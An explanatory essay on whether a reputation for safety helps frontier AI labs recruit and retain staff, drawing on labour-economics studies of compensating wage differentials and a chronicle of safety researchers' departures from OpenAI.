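# Moves of safety researchers between frontier AI labs as evidence that a safety reputation attracts talent

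## Why an AI company might fund safety research in order to recruit

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their safety researchers mainly work on making AI systems behave as intended or assessing their dangers, while their capability researchers mainly work on making the systems more capable. In December 2020 seven people left OpenAI and went on to found Anthropic. Safety researchers have moved between the labs ever since, and commentators tend to treat these moves as evidence that a reputation for safety helps a lab hire. This view easily leads to the claim that labs fund safety research partly because it helps them recruit.

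### The work and the market for it

Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) quotes a post in which he named three subjects for his new team. One was scalable oversight, finding ways for people to check AI work that is too long or too hard for them to check unaided. Another was weak-to-strong generalization, the study of how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. The third was automated alignment research, in which AI systems do part of the safety research.

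Many people in the field use the word "safety" to cover more than Leike's three subjects. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called the word a "little bit overloaded" in a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) published, and she listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber warfare, child safety and election misinformation. A count of safety researchers that includes child safety staff will be larger than one limited to Leike's subjects, so a count means little unless readers know which subjects it covers.

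The four big labs also compete with start-ups run by their former staff. When OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever set up a company called SSI, OpenAI made counteroffers to people he was recruiting, reportedly including retention bonuses of more than $2 million and equity increases of $20 million or more (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Some top OpenAI researchers can earn over $10 million a year.

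A research team costs little, though, compared with the rest of a frontier lab's budget. Anthropic gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17.0 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that each employee costs the company over $100,000 per month. At that rate, an illustrative 300 safety researchers would cost $360 million a year, or about half a percent of annual revenue at the third-quarter pace.

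One reason such a company would worry about 300 people applies to all research staff. Computing power is only as useful as the people directing it can make it, and few people have experience directing it at this scale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2024 that "talent density beats talent mass". According to Contrary Research, the company had just grown from about 300 people to 950 in under a year, then slowed hiring to keep quality up.

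Another reason applies specifically to safety staff, whose work can affect when a finished model starts to bring in revenue. In the Stanford interview, Daniela Amodei described holding back a new class of model that customers wanted until the company was confident that people had patched the software weaknesses the model could exploit. A lab with too few people who can make that judgement will either wait longer or release the model knowing less about the risk.

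### The talent motive and its three claims

The talent motive for funding safety work is that it helps a lab hire or keep staff. This motive depends on three assumptions, any of which could be false while the others are true. The first is that spending on safety improves the lab's safety reputation, meaning what current and prospective staff believe about how seriously the lab takes safety, whether or not they are right. The second is that this reputation changes who applies, who accepts an offer and who stays. The third is that the staff hired or kept this way are worth more to the lab than what it spends.

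Spending on safety research may not earn a company a reputation for safety. OpenAI announced a large superalignment team, never gave it the promised resources, and disbanded it within a year, as Lazzaro recounts. This probably hurt the company's reputation more than never announcing the team would have. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, yet some safety specialists now regard the company as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

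A lab may also gain a reputation for safety without spending much. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that existential risk was for years an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic to discuss, and that discussing it set the company apart from its competitors. If talking about safety is enough to attract recruits, the wish to recruit doesn't give a lab a reason to fund safety research.

A safety reputation can help a company hire people without helping it keep them. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation and resigned that September over safety concerns. Such a reputation attracts people who care about safety, and they are also the most likely to leave when the company disappoints them. Applications, acceptances and length of stay are therefore separate measures, and a gain in one may come with a loss in another.

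To judge whether the recruiting gain justifies funding safety work, a company has to count the computing power it takes and the product delays it sometimes causes, as well as salaries. Dario Amodei complained of the burden in a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February. He said that Anthropic was under heavy commercial pressure and that the company made things "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff".

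Three claims follow, and evidence for one is often passed off as evidence for another:

- (a) A safety reputation attracts safety researchers.
- (b) It also attracts capability researchers.
- (c) The gain repays the cost.

Claim (a) is the easiest to believe. People who have chosen to work on AI safety presumably prefer an employer that takes it seriously. But (a) alone gives a lab only a weak commercial reason to spend on safety, because the people this spending attracts are the safety researchers it pays for.

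Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lab with 300 safety researchers would normally pay them $360 million in total, but its reputation lets it pay a tenth less. Economists call this gap a compensating differential, meaning the pay a worker gives up to get something else of value in a job, or the extra pay needed to accept its absence. The lab saves $36 million but is still $324 million worse off than if it had no safety programme. No discount on safety salaries could bring the programme's net cost below zero.

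Suppose that (b) is true as well, and that 3,000 capability researchers and engineers at the same average cost would also accept a tenth less. That saves another $360 million, so the programme has paid for itself, at least if one ignores computing power and delays. One can then test (c) by comparing safety research with a ten percent raise, which the lab could have given those 3,000 people for the same $360 million. Safety research is the better recruiting tool only if it does more than the raise would have done to attract and keep them. Some of the gain might take another form, such as hiring someone who would not have come at any salary, but the comparison still applies.

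A lab can have commercial reasons for safety work that are unrelated to hiring. Daniela Amodei told the Stanford audience that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and that businesses do not want models that make things up or produce harmful output. If safety research pays for itself through customers, a lab would fund it even if no applicant cared, so it is hard to infer from a lab's safety budget whether it is trying to attract talent.

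### Who has made the claim

Lazzaro's article, which Fortune published in May 2024 within days of Leike's move, is an early and clear statement of the idea. Lazzaro wrote that discussion of the contest for AI staff had until then mostly concerned multimillion-dollar pay and access to the specialized chips that AI work needs. To Lazzaro, Leike's move to a rival for nearly the same job suggested that "demonstrated commitment to safety may become an increasingly important factor". Lazzaro also makes a version of claim (b), suggesting that engineers who build AI systems might avoid a company they think reckless because they fear the public will blame them for the harm, but gives no example of an engineer who did so. The evidence in the article is Leike, Anthropic's founders and a run of resignations at OpenAI, and it mostly concerns people who already worked on safety or cared about it. Lazzaro's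 wording ("may", "might") is suitably cautious.

Anthropic's leaders use the phrase "race to the top". In November 2026 a company spokesperson told Nolan this meant trying to show that a careful lab can succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". In 2024 Dario Amodei said in TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* that the company did not mean to portray its competitors as villains, and that it hoped to move the whole industry to a point "where everyone can be the good guy". His example was the Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of safety commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. Recruiting is one way such a race could work, since a lab that loses staff to a safer competitor has a reason to copy it. But neither statement mentions recruiting, and Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that shared pressure from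 regulators could also explain why the labs' policies look alike.

More direct statements came in 2025. At an event held by the magazine WIRED, Daniela Amodei said that Anthropic's commitment to a more ethical model had helped it keep staff, and that new arrivals report "there's something about the mission and the values" (*Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*). This is the closest an Anthropic founder comes to asserting the middle link of the talent motive. But the new arrivals had already accepted the job, and they were talking to an employer that would welcome that answer. People who turned Anthropic down might have given a different account, and Amodei did not say whether the new arrivals were safety researchers or technical staff in general.

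Her brother made a similar argument that summer, when Meta was offering very large sums to other labs' employees. He said on the Big Technology Podcast that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning alignment with the mission. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* quotes the remark and adds that strong models draw staff too. Anthropic assigns each recruit a level and does not negotiate it, and he refused to make exceptions to counter individual offers. Fortune (2025) reports that he called the episode a "unifying moment". AInauten's *Anthropic CEO Credits 'Mission' for Staff Retention* reports that he still credited the mission with keeping competitors away from his staff when annualized revenue had passed $19 billion, but by then staff also had a good financial reason to stay.

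By August 2026 his reported view was less confident. Fortune (2026) wrote that he feared the company's enormous financial incentives would make it harder to retain people committed to the mission, while it was offering base salaries above $400,000. The Next Web traced a version of the worry to one source in an Axios report, who said he thought new hires were coming for the money. It also noted that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI lab. High pay counts somewhat against the talent motive, since a company that attracts staff through its safety reputation should be able to pay them less. It does not refute the motive, because the relevant comparison is with what Anthropic would have to pay if it had a worse reputation, which nobody observes.

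The company gives investors yet another account of its commitment to safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, presents its legal form as consistent with a commitment to AI safety. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Recruits and shareholders may want to hear opposite things about how much a lab will sacrifice, and both can read the filing.

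This reporting covers OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly for other ways of retaining staff. Nolan's 2025 article describes OpenAI's bonuses and DeepMind's noncompete clauses, which reportedly bar some researchers from joining a competitor for six to twelve months on full pay. Neither company makes a safety argument in the article. The case that safety helps a lab recruit therefore rests heavily on Anthropic's statements about itself, and Anthropic benefits if people believe them.

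### Rival explanations, and push and pull

A researcher may move to a lab with a good safety reputation for reasons other than that reputation. Six of these reasons are common enough to check in every case.

- Pay and equity: Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 was about to make many of its employees millionaires, as Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, wrote that day.
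- Company growth: a lab that is expanding fast has more openings, quicker promotion and, often, the product that engineers already like to use.
- Computing resources: a safety researcher who cannot get enough chips to run experiments may leave for a lab that supplies them.
- Research freedom: Anthropic's staff praise its autonomy and open intellectual debate, according to the report by the venture capital firm SignalFire on which Nolan drew in 2025.
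- Colleagues: people follow people they trust, and before Anthropic existed its seven founders included two former roommates and two managers, the Amodeis, to whom the other five had reported at OpenAI.
- Conflict at the old employer: some former employees told Nolan that personal friction between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contributed to the original split.

Several of these reasons for moving overlap with safety. If a lab gives its safety team too few chips, a researcher who leaves over it could truthfully cite either the shortage or the doubt it raised about the lab's sincerity. Other reasons, such as equity, are easier to separate from safety. Equity rises in value for everyone who holds it, so if it were the only reason for moving, safety researchers and capability researchers would move in similar proportions.

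Economists who study migration distinguish push, which drives a person out of one place, from pull, which draws the person to a particular new one. The same distinction applies to employers, but it can be hard to draw, and Anthropic's seven founders may have felt both. Daniela Amodei says that they were "running towards something versus running away from something", towards a company that put safety and responsibility first. Several former employees gave Nolan an account that is mostly push, in which the founders did not trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology and thought they did not take safety seriously enough.

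How much a lab should spend on safety research to recruit depends on whether researchers are pushed out of other labs or pulled towards the one with the best safety reputation. If they leave labs they think reckless and then scatter to universities, government, start-ups and whichever competitor has an opening, a lab needs to spend only enough to avoid driving its own researchers away. If they go disproportionately to the lab with the best safety reputation, a lab has a reason to outspend its competitors. The two cases can't be distinguished by counting departures or by comparing moves in each direction between two labs, as SignalFire did when it reported that eight engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. It would help to know where else the researchers who left could have gone, and what they turned down.

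## Experiments and surveys on whether workers accept less pay for an employer's conduct

An offer that a researcher turned down is useful evidence because it helps put a price on the difference between two employers. Economists describe the choice with a formula in which each worker picks the job with the highest value of

ln(pay) + b × (safety reputation) + c × (everything else) + chance

The natural logarithm, ln, makes a 10 percent raise count the same at any salary. "Everything else" covers colleagues, computing power, location and other reasons for moving, and "chance" covers quirks such as a good interview. The number b is the compensating differential. If one lab scores 1 for safety reputation, another scores 0 and they are otherwise alike, a researcher with b = 0.1 would join the first for about 10 percent less pay.

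Suppose a researcher accepts $0.8 million a year and turns down $1.0 million. The gap in ln(pay) is 0.22, so the other terms must favour the lower offer by at least that much. She therefore values the non-pay differences between the two jobs, taken together, at 20 percent or more of the higher pay. We can't tell from her choice how much of that value comes from safety. She might care only about her future colleagues, in which case b is zero.

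A researcher who accepts $0.8 million over a rival offer of $1 million may not be making a sacrifice. If half of the $0.8 million is equity that she expects to double, the offer is worth $1.2 million to her, with $0.4 million in cash and $0.8 million in shares. Growth of 50 percent would be enough to match the rival offer. At a company whose value is rising fast, a researcher can therefore appear to take a pay cut when she expects a raise.

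The value of b also varies from person to person, which limits what a lab can save. Anthropic does not negotiate a recruit's level, so it can't easily pay less to the people who care most about safety. A lab with that policy has to pay devoted recruits as much as it takes to attract the least devoted person it needs.

To estimate b, economists need comparisons in which "everything else" stays roughly the same. They can compare several job offers made to the same person, or randomly vary what applicants learn about an employer.

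### Several offers to one scientist

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, took the first approach with biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job and looking for a permanent one. His main sample was 164 offers to 66 people who each had at least two. For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the recruit could continue existing research.

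Across all the offers, employers that gave more scientific freedom did not pay less, probably because the best scientists get both more money and more freedom. When Stern compared only offers made to the same person, the offers with more freedom paid less, and this held when he left out university jobs. Comparing average pay at two AI labs could mislead in the same way. If the lab with the better safety reputation also hires stronger researchers, its average pay could be higher even if each of them accepted less than they could have earned elsewhere.

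Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture slides, lays out the model behind the study. Allowing science has two effects on pay. Scientists like it, which lets a firm pay them less, but it may also make them more productive, and they may get a share of that gain. In symbols, the wage is

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ − αₛ) × SCI

where SCI is 1 if the firm allows science and 0 if it doesn't, γ is the scientist's ability, β₀ is what a unit of ability earns the firm without science, βₛ is the extra it earns with science, φ is the share of the extra that goes to the scientist, and αₛ is the scientist's taste for science. Pay falls only if αₛ is larger than φβₛ. The same could be true of safety work. If it helps a lab sell its models and staff share in the proceeds, the lab may pay more than its rivals while employing people who would have come for less.

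The method assumes that all of a candidate's offers were equally serious and that firms offering more freedom did not differ in some other way that affects pay. Stern checked some of this and found that accepted offers looked much like rejected ones, and that candidates with several offers looked much like those with one.

Freedom to publish, though, is part of a scientist's own work rather than the employer's conduct. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, separates purpose in the work itself from purpose in the setting where it is done. A safety researcher who joins a lab with a strong safety programme may get both. A capability researcher who joins the same lab gets only the second, since the job is still to make the models more capable. Stern's result is therefore much stronger evidence that safety work attracts safety researchers than that it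 attracts everyone else.

### Messages about an employer's conduct

Burbano tested the second kind of purpose with two experiments on people who did not know they were being studied. The first used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Burbano posed as a firm and offered a one-minute job interpreting an image, for up to 30 cents. Only some workers first saw a message about the firm's charitable giving. All of them then named the lowest payment they would accept. Burbano drew a payment at random and gave the job only to workers who had said they would accept it, so nobody could gain by misstating their minimum.

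The 92 workers who saw no message asked for 15.8 cents on average, and the 342 who saw one asked for 14.0 cents. In Burbano's regression, the reduction is about 12 percent, but the evidence is weak because the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. The reduction came almost entirely from workers with a perfect approval rating from past employers. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that difference. This finding is relevant to labs that compete for the best people, but only about 23 of the workers who saw no message had perfect ratings, so the comparison group is small.

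For the second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up that was hiring freelancers for data entry on Elance, an online marketplace. The 79 applicants named their own price. Those who read that the company wanted to have a positive social and environmental impact bid $73 on average, 44 percent less than the $131 average for the rest.

That figure is probably too high. Leaving out two extreme bids and some of the control variables cuts the estimated effect from about $49 to $28. Burbano acknowledges that the message also praised the company's service to consumers. It ended with the hope that applicants "will support us in our efforts to be a socially responsible company", which an applicant could easily take as a request for a lower bid.

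Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, ran a larger experiment that comes close to the comparison a lab would want to make. They set up a data-entry firm and advertised in 12 American cities. All 1,103 people who replied got an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. Roughly half the emails had four extra sentences saying that the firm served some charitable clients and charged them only what the work cost. The share who went on to apply was as follows.

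| | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral email | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| Email with the charitable message | 38.2% | 49.4% |

The four-sentence message raised applications by 8.4 percentage points, about three quarters of the 11-point increase from the 36 percent raise, which was worth $4 an hour. That ratio is less certain than the margins of error reported by Hedblom and colleagues suggest, because they are far too narrow for groups of 250 to 310 people. The group sizes imply a 95 percent range of roughly 3 to 14 points for the message and 5 to 17 for the raise. The message very probably increased applications, but its effect could have been much smaller than that of the raise or slightly larger.

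They then hired 170 of the applicants, choosing at random within each group so that differences in performance would reflect who had applied. People who had read the charitable message worked an estimated 15 percent faster and were slightly more accurate, but chose to work fewer hours. On balance, each unit of output cost the firm less. Hedblom and colleagues calculate that a $1 million annual programme of social responsibility would pay for itself at a firm with more than 411 such workers, a break-even cost of about $2,400 per worker. The case for a lab's safety budget has the same structure, but this calculation depends on a model of how 170 people behaved over ten days.

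Findings differ somewhat on why such messages work, which affects who is likely to respond to them. In Burbano's first experiment, the workers who asked for less pay tended to be those who took the message as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them well. Feeling good about the charity had little separate connection with the pay they asked for. These survey results are only correlations, though. Nearly everyone wants fair treatment, so a safety reputation that works this way could attract capability researchers as easily as safety researchers. A later set of experiments, *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019), found that a message about charitable giving made gig workers more willing to do extra work, and that people with a strong concern for others responded most. If a safety reputation works like that, it will mainly attract people who already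 care about safety.

Other results are less favourable to employers. Hedblom and colleagues mention an experiment by List and Momeni in which an employer's social responsibility led some employees to misbehave more at work. Burbano notes that comparisons of pay at nonprofit and for-profit employers have given mixed results, perhaps because the two attract workers of different ability.

### Pay at employers with a good reputation

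Experiments with short jobs can't show whether people keep accepting lower pay year after year. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, studied this using Swedish records covering the private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate 95 sectors for environmental sustainability, then compared pay in the top fifth of sectors with pay elsewhere. The main analysis covers men because Sweden's military had tested their cognitive and other skills at enlistment, which allowed comparisons between men with similar scores in the same occupation and year.

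Men in the most sustainable sectors earned about 8 percent less. For IT specialists, the group closest to AI staff, the gap was about 10 percent. In 2021, Krueger and colleagues had put the overall gap at about 10 percent and reported that it was wider for highly skilled workers.

The obvious objection is that sustainable sectors differ from others in many ways. The NZ Herald, reporting on an earlier version of the work, gives research and health among the sectors that people rated highest, and oil drilling, coal mining and carmaking among the lowest. Oil companies may simply have more profit to share with their accountants than hospitals do. Krueger and colleagues took several steps to deal with this:

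- They followed individuals who moved between sustainable and other sectors, and found a gap of about 5 percent. It was about the same for people who moved around the time of a mass layoff, when the worker had less say over when to leave.
- They checked whether lower pay bought shorter hours or faster promotion. It bought neither, and a gap remained after more than ten years with an employer.
- They compared firms within the same narrow industry, using environmental ratings from MSCI, a company that sells such ratings to investors. Workers at the top-rated firms earned about 4 percent less than others in the industry.

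The 4 percent figure is probably the best guide to competition between frontier labs, because they are also firms in one industry with different reputations. It is much smaller than the experimental results. At the hypothetical lab with 300 safety researchers, where a 10 percent discount on the pay of capability staff covered the whole safety payroll, a 4 percent discount would cover two fifths of it.

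The pay gap was nearly 10 percent among people who never moved between the two types of sector, about twice the gap among movers. Krueger and colleagues suggest that people who stay have stronger preferences. If AI researchers are similar, studying only those who switch labs will miss many of the people who care most about an employer's conduct.

In the Swedish records, wages were also higher in years when a firm had bad news about its environmental, social or governance conduct. In the version that the NZ Herald covered, the increase was about 6.5 percent and came the following year. This fits the idea that employers with a bad reputation have to pay workers more, but "social" news includes news about how a firm treats its workers. A firm that raises pay after a scandal over working conditions may just be fixing the problem.

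### Ranking employers by where workers go

All of these studies estimate how much pay workers would give up for a particular feature of a job. Sorkin (2018), in *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference*, instead used workers' moves between employers to infer which employers they prefer overall. This is the closest parallel in labour economics to the argument that Anthropic must be the more attractive lab because people move there from OpenAI.

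Sorkin explains the idea with two firms, A and B, of equal size. Each makes the same number of offers to randomly chosen workers at the other. If more people accept A's offers than B's, workers must prefer A. If B also pays more, A must be better in some way other than pay.

Real economies have far more firms, and Sorkin's American data covered about half a million. To rank them, he adapted PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which a page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. Similarly, a good employer hires from other good employers and loses few people. A firm's value can be calculated as the number of people who join it, each weighted by the value of the firm they left, divided by the number who leave. Ten recruits from a firm that people rarely leave therefore count for more than ten from a firm that people often leave.

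Sorkin then corrected for three other causes of movement. He adjusted for firm size, because a big firm has more people who could leave. He estimated each firm's share of job offers from its hiring of people without jobs, because a firm that makes many offers will gain more people. He also corrected for layoffs, which he inferred from whether an unusual number of colleagues left at the same time. After these corrections, differences in the non-pay aspects of jobs accounted for over half of the variation in earnings between firms.

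The corrections can completely change what a ratio of moves suggests. In a hypothetical case, lab A has 1,000 researchers and lab B has 4,000. Lab A makes offers to 160 of B's researchers and 80 accept, while lab B makes offers to 20 of A's researchers and 10 accept. Eight people move to A for every one who moves to B, but half of those who get an offer accept it in both directions, so there is no sign that researchers prefer A. SignalFire's eight-to-one ratio for engineers moving from OpenAI to Anthropic is hard to interpret without similar information about offers.

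The method also depends on assumptions that fit frontier labs poorly. It assumes that workers have the same preferences apart from individual quirks, but the talent motive is partly about whether safety researchers and capability researchers want different things. It also assumes that firms don't tailor offers to individuals, and it leaves out counteroffers, which OpenAI has used to keep people. The layoff correction would have to account for cases like OpenAI's superalignment team, whose members could not have stayed on the team because it no longer existed. Even a perfect ranking would give only the combined value of everything except pay, without separating safety from colleagues, computing power and other factors.

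### What researchers say they want

In a survey for *The Price of Silence*, Roach and Sauermann asked 1,400 junior life scientists to consider industry jobs that allowed publishing and jobs that restricted it. How much pay they thought publishing was worth varied widely, and some would have given it up for no extra pay. Stern's average does not show this variation. An AI lab would want to know how b varies too, because an average of 5 percent could mean that everyone cares a little or that a few people care a lot and the rest not at all. In the second case, the reputation would help the lab hire only that small group.

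The best-known survey of AI staff about an employer's conduct was published in 2020 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It covered how AI professionals in American industry felt about projects funded by the Department of Defense. Most were positive or neutral, and they were more willing to take part if the project had a humanitarian use. The results suggest that AI staff disagree about what counts as bad conduct and that their view depends on the details. But the survey predates ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest. People's feelings about a customer also don't show how much pay they would give up to avoid working for it.

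Answers to hypothetical questions are also a poor guide to the size of the effect. Burbano cites research showing that people's answers do not always match what they do when the choice is real, especially when the choice involves helping others. Survey respondents give up nothing by saying they would take a 20 percent pay cut for a responsible employer. Surveys are more useful for identifying who cares most than for estimating b.

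### From data entry to million-dollar salaries

None of these studies sampled researchers at a frontier lab. The effect probably runs in the same direction for them, because it appears among biologists, freelancers, data-entry workers and the Swedish workforce. Krueger and colleagues also cite similar survey and experimental evidence from Brazil and Switzerland.

Burbano's 12 percent was less than 2 cents, while 12 percent of a $2 million package is $240,000 a year. The formula treats these as the same sacrifice because it uses the logarithm of pay, a convenient assumption that nobody has checked at such salaries. In the Swedish data, wealthier workers were slightly less likely to be in sustainable sectors, and the difference vanished when the economists followed the same people over time. This does not support the argument that people who already have millions will give up a larger share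 of their pay because they have less use for the money.

Researchers also know much more about their employers than the people in the experiments did. A freelancer who reads that an unknown start-up wants to help the community knows almost nothing else about it. A researcher choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic has probably read about both for years and can ask friends who work there. Such a person will learn little from a new safety announcement, and a false one may backfire when the friends contradict it. But a reputation that has survived this kind of checking may influence researchers more than four sentences in an email would.

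When employers bid for particular people, a good reputation may benefit an employer without lowering pay. Faced with Meta's very large offers in 2025, a lab that staff trusted could have matched less of the money or kept more of its people at the same pay. Only the first would produce a wage gap like the one Krueger and colleagues measured. Acceptance rates and departures therefore matter at least as much as salaries in judging whether a safety reputation benefits a lab.

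The experiments also used conduct that hardly anyone objects to, such as giving to charity. AI safety is more divisive. Some researchers think the risks are exaggerated and may expect a strong safety programme to cause delays, which would make their b negative. Others distrust every company that builds frontier models, however good its reputation. A lab that spends more on safety could gain some recruits and put off others, and it can't learn from an experiment about charitable giving which group is larger.

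## Safety researchers who left OpenAI and where they went

Most of the cited moves between frontier labs began at OpenAI. The public record usually shows when someone left and sometimes where they went, but almost never what other offers they had.

### The group that founded Anthropic

Seven people left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic, and others soon followed. At least 13 people made the move in that first period, and many of them were not safety researchers. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, and Jack Clark had been policy director. Among those who had worked on safety, Chris Olah had led the interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model, and Tom Henighan had been on the safety team. Dario Amodei had led safety teams before his promotion to vice president of research.

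OpenAI also had a seven-person team working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its leader, Paul Christiano, left and founded a non-profit. A couple of years after the split, four of the seven still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. These counts come from public profiles and could be off by a person or two. If people had moved in 2020 mainly because they wanted a safer employer, some of Anthropic's first recruits should have come from this team.

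The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI is weak evidence that a safety reputation attracts talent, because Anthropic did not exist in December 2020 and so had no reputation. The founders were also joining colleagues they knew, and they would own a large part of whatever they built. Their departure is good evidence of how they felt about OpenAI.

### The superalignment team and the exits of 2024

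OpenAI set up its superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, jointly ran the team of about 20. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that OpenAI pledged a fifth of its existing computing power to the work and hoped to solve the problem within four years.

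William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo left in early 2024, and OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information. In May, Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other. Leike complained that safety had lost out to products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sutskever praised the company's leaders and said he was leaving for a personal project, which turned out to be the start-up SSI. OpenAI then dissolved their team.

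Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) named eight more people who had left by late August: Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman, who also joined Anthropic.

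Miles Brundage left in October after more than six years, planning to do AI policy research through a non-profit. He had led the AGI Readiness team, which advised on how OpenAI and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's name for systems that can do most economically valuable work. Brundage said OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish.

Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggests another reason for Brundage's departure, which Brundage did not give. OpenAI had narrowed his job over the years as it hired more senior policy staff, and it was now breaking up his team and moving his economics researchers under a new chief economist. Someone in that position might leave regardless of what he thought of the company's attitude to safety. Brundage also wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, and he still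 encouraged people to work at OpenAI if they took their influence on its culture seriously.

### Later exits

Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's safety research on mental health, left about a year after Brundage and then joined Anthropic. She studied how chatbots affect their current users, so her move suggests that Anthropic's appeal was not limited to people worried about far more powerful systems.

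In early 2026 OpenAI closed its mission alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to promote its stated aim that AGI should benefit everyone. The seven members moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The closure led to no immediate departures, although commentators often list team closures alongside resignations. Achiam left in July after nearly nine years at the company. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) reports that he told staff no single incident had prompted his departure and that he would keep working on safe AI outside the major labs.

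Days later, news broke that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving too. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had led safety systems since 2024, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one vice president. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the change would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The merger could also be seen as a demotion for safety, but Gizmodo, which joked about the turnover in Heidecke's job, found no direct evidence for that view.

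Senior staff outside safety also left OpenAI that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the chief executive's deputy, the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer all left within about a month. The safety staff it lists as leaving include Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. One source told Axios that the company was clearing out leaders who had underperformed. If that is true of any of the safety leaders, their departure was at least as much OpenAI's choice as their own.

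David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches, left in late September and published an essay in The Atlantic criticising the company's culture. He had been there three and a half years and called himself one of its longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), so most of OpenAI's staff had joined after him. Rapid growth explains much of this, but it also means that few people who were at OpenAI in 2022 remain in any department.

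News coverage tends to inflate these people's jobs, so a count of departed heads of safety based on headlines would be too high. The headline of Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026) calls Robinson the head of the safety systems team, but *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) says he led transparency work on the safety team. In July, a day or two before Heidecke's exit became public, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) had already given the title "safety chief" to an executive who worked on safety and policy.

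### Where they went

The table lists people who worked on safety or on policy for advanced AI and whose departures from OpenAI became public. It leaves out anyone OpenAI dismissed.

| Who | Work at OpenAI | Left | Next | Source for the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven founders of Anthropic | Research, engineering, policy and safety | December 2020 | Anthropic | Nolan |
| William Saunders | Safety research | Early 2024 | Not confirmed | Hetzner |
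| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | April 2024 | AI Futures Project, a non-profit | Goldman |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, joint head of superalignment | May 2024 | SSI, his own start-up | Meyer |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, joint head of superalignment | May 2024 | Anthropic | The Verge |
| Bills, Burda, Burns, Kirchner, Markov, Uesato, Wu | Safety research | By August 2024 | Not confirmed | Goldman |
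| John Schulman | Co-founder | By August 2024 | Anthropic | Meyer |
| Miles Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Non-profit policy research | Meyer |
| Andrea Vallone | Head of mental health safety research | Late 2025 | Anthropic | Gizmodo |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Former head of safety teams | July 2026 | Not confirmed | Axios |
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist | July 2026 | Planned work outside the major labs | AInauten |
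| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | July 2026 | Not confirmed | Stan |
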